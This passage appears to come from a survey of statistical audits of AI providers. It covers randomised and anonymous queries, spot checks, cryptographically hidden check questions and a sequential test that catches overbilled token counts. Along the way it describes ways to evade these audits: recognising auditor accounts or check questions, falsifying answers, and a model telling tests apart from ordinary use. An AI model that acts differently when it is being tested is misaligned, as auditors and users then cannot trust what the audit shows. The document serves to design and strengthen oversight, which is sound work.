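**Random order.** The auditor can mix queries on all the rules, send them from ordinary accounts and keep sending a few on closed rules as decoys, so that the provider can't easily tell which rule is still open. This doesn't help if the provider recognises the auditor's accounts and behaves well on all their queries, or if the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. The auditor should also keep the detailed plan private until the audit ends, with a sealed, time-stamped copy so that readers can check that the plan did not change.

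**Later spot checks.** The auditor can recheck closed rules at random times from new accounts. If a rule's violation rate has risen to 30%, a fresh e-process needs about 26 responses to detect the rise. At five checks per rule per week, this takes about five weeks and, for 46 rules, more than 1,000 queries. Spot checks discourage a provider from relaxing compliance as soon as a rule closes, but customers are exposed to violations until the auditor detects them. A small relapse may go unnoticed for months, and a provider that recognises the new accounts can evade these checks too.

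To check whether a model treats the auditor differently from ordinary users, the auditor can send the same prompts from a known account and an anonymous one, then apply Richter and colleagues' test to the two sets of responses. If the model breaks the rule 15% of the time for ordinary users and never for the auditor, about 33 pairs are enough to show the difference. This works only if the provider cannot tell that the anonymous account belongs to the auditor.

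The auditor can fix the answers in advance by collecting responses to all the prompts before labelling any of them, then label them in random order and stop early. This saves labels and prevents the provider from reacting to the stopping rule. But *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that, in audits generally, a provider can manipulate the answers more easily when it sees all the questions first. The auditor also can't use earlier answers to choose later questions.

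Godinot and colleagues use cryptography to reduce that drawback. The provider answers a large set of questions and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves a subset through private information retrieval, a technique that hides the auditor's selection from the provider. In an ordinary fairness audit with 400 questions split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide a gap of one percentage point above the tolerance by changing two answers. When the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it has to falsify many more to hide the same gap.

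More falsified answers are easier to catch with check questions, whose true answers the auditor already knows. If a provider changes m of n answers and the auditor includes k check questions, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − r × m/n)ᵏ,

where r is the probability that the provider doesn't recognise a check question. With five changes in 36 answers and ten check questions, the chance is 78%, or 51% if the provider recognises half of the check questions. Their method is easiest to apply to classifiers with fixed answers. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so one changed response is not proof of manipulation. A provider could also use a more careful model for the entire set of questions, and hiding the subset would not prevent this.

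### An audit of token bills

In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) designed a sequential audit for cases where the provider has a reason to cheat. Customers usually pay for each token in a response, but the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A provider could report "Morocco" as three tokens when the model generated it as one, and the customer would see the same word and pay more.

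The auditor needs the model's next-token probabilities, which are available for open models and which a regulator might require for others. For each response, the auditor uses them to estimate how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text. The estimate is random but correct on average. The evidence is then multiplied by

1 + λ × (reported number of tokens − estimated number),

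where λ controls the size of the bet. If the provider reports honestly, this factor averages 1, and the chance of a false accusation is at most 5%. If the provider overstates the count on average, the evidence tends to grow, whatever method the provider uses to choose the extra tokens. Velasco and colleagues prove that, with suitable bets, the audit catches such a provider after a finite number of queries on average.

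The simulations covered providers of Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, with prompts from a public chatbot comparison site and up to 100 queries per audit. The audit produced no false accusations in 150 runs against an honest provider for each model. The simulations also covered two ways of cheating. One splits tokens at random, and the other reports a split only if the model could plausibly have produced it. The audit detected both within about 70 responses, and faster when the overcharging was greater.

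The false-accusation limit requires the factor never to be negative. Velasco and colleagues chose λ from 400 honest responses for each model and left a 10% margin, but an unusual response could in principle still make the factor negative. They checked that this did not happen in their experiments.

Unlike most compliance audits, this one has an independent standard for every bill, which is the model's probabilities. However, the proof that it detects cheating assumes that the provider reports tokens the same way during the audit as at other times. Velasco and colleagues leave for future work the case of providers that change their behaviour to avoid detection. An auditor could address this by testing bills that ordinary customers have already received, since the provider issued them before it could know that anyone would check.
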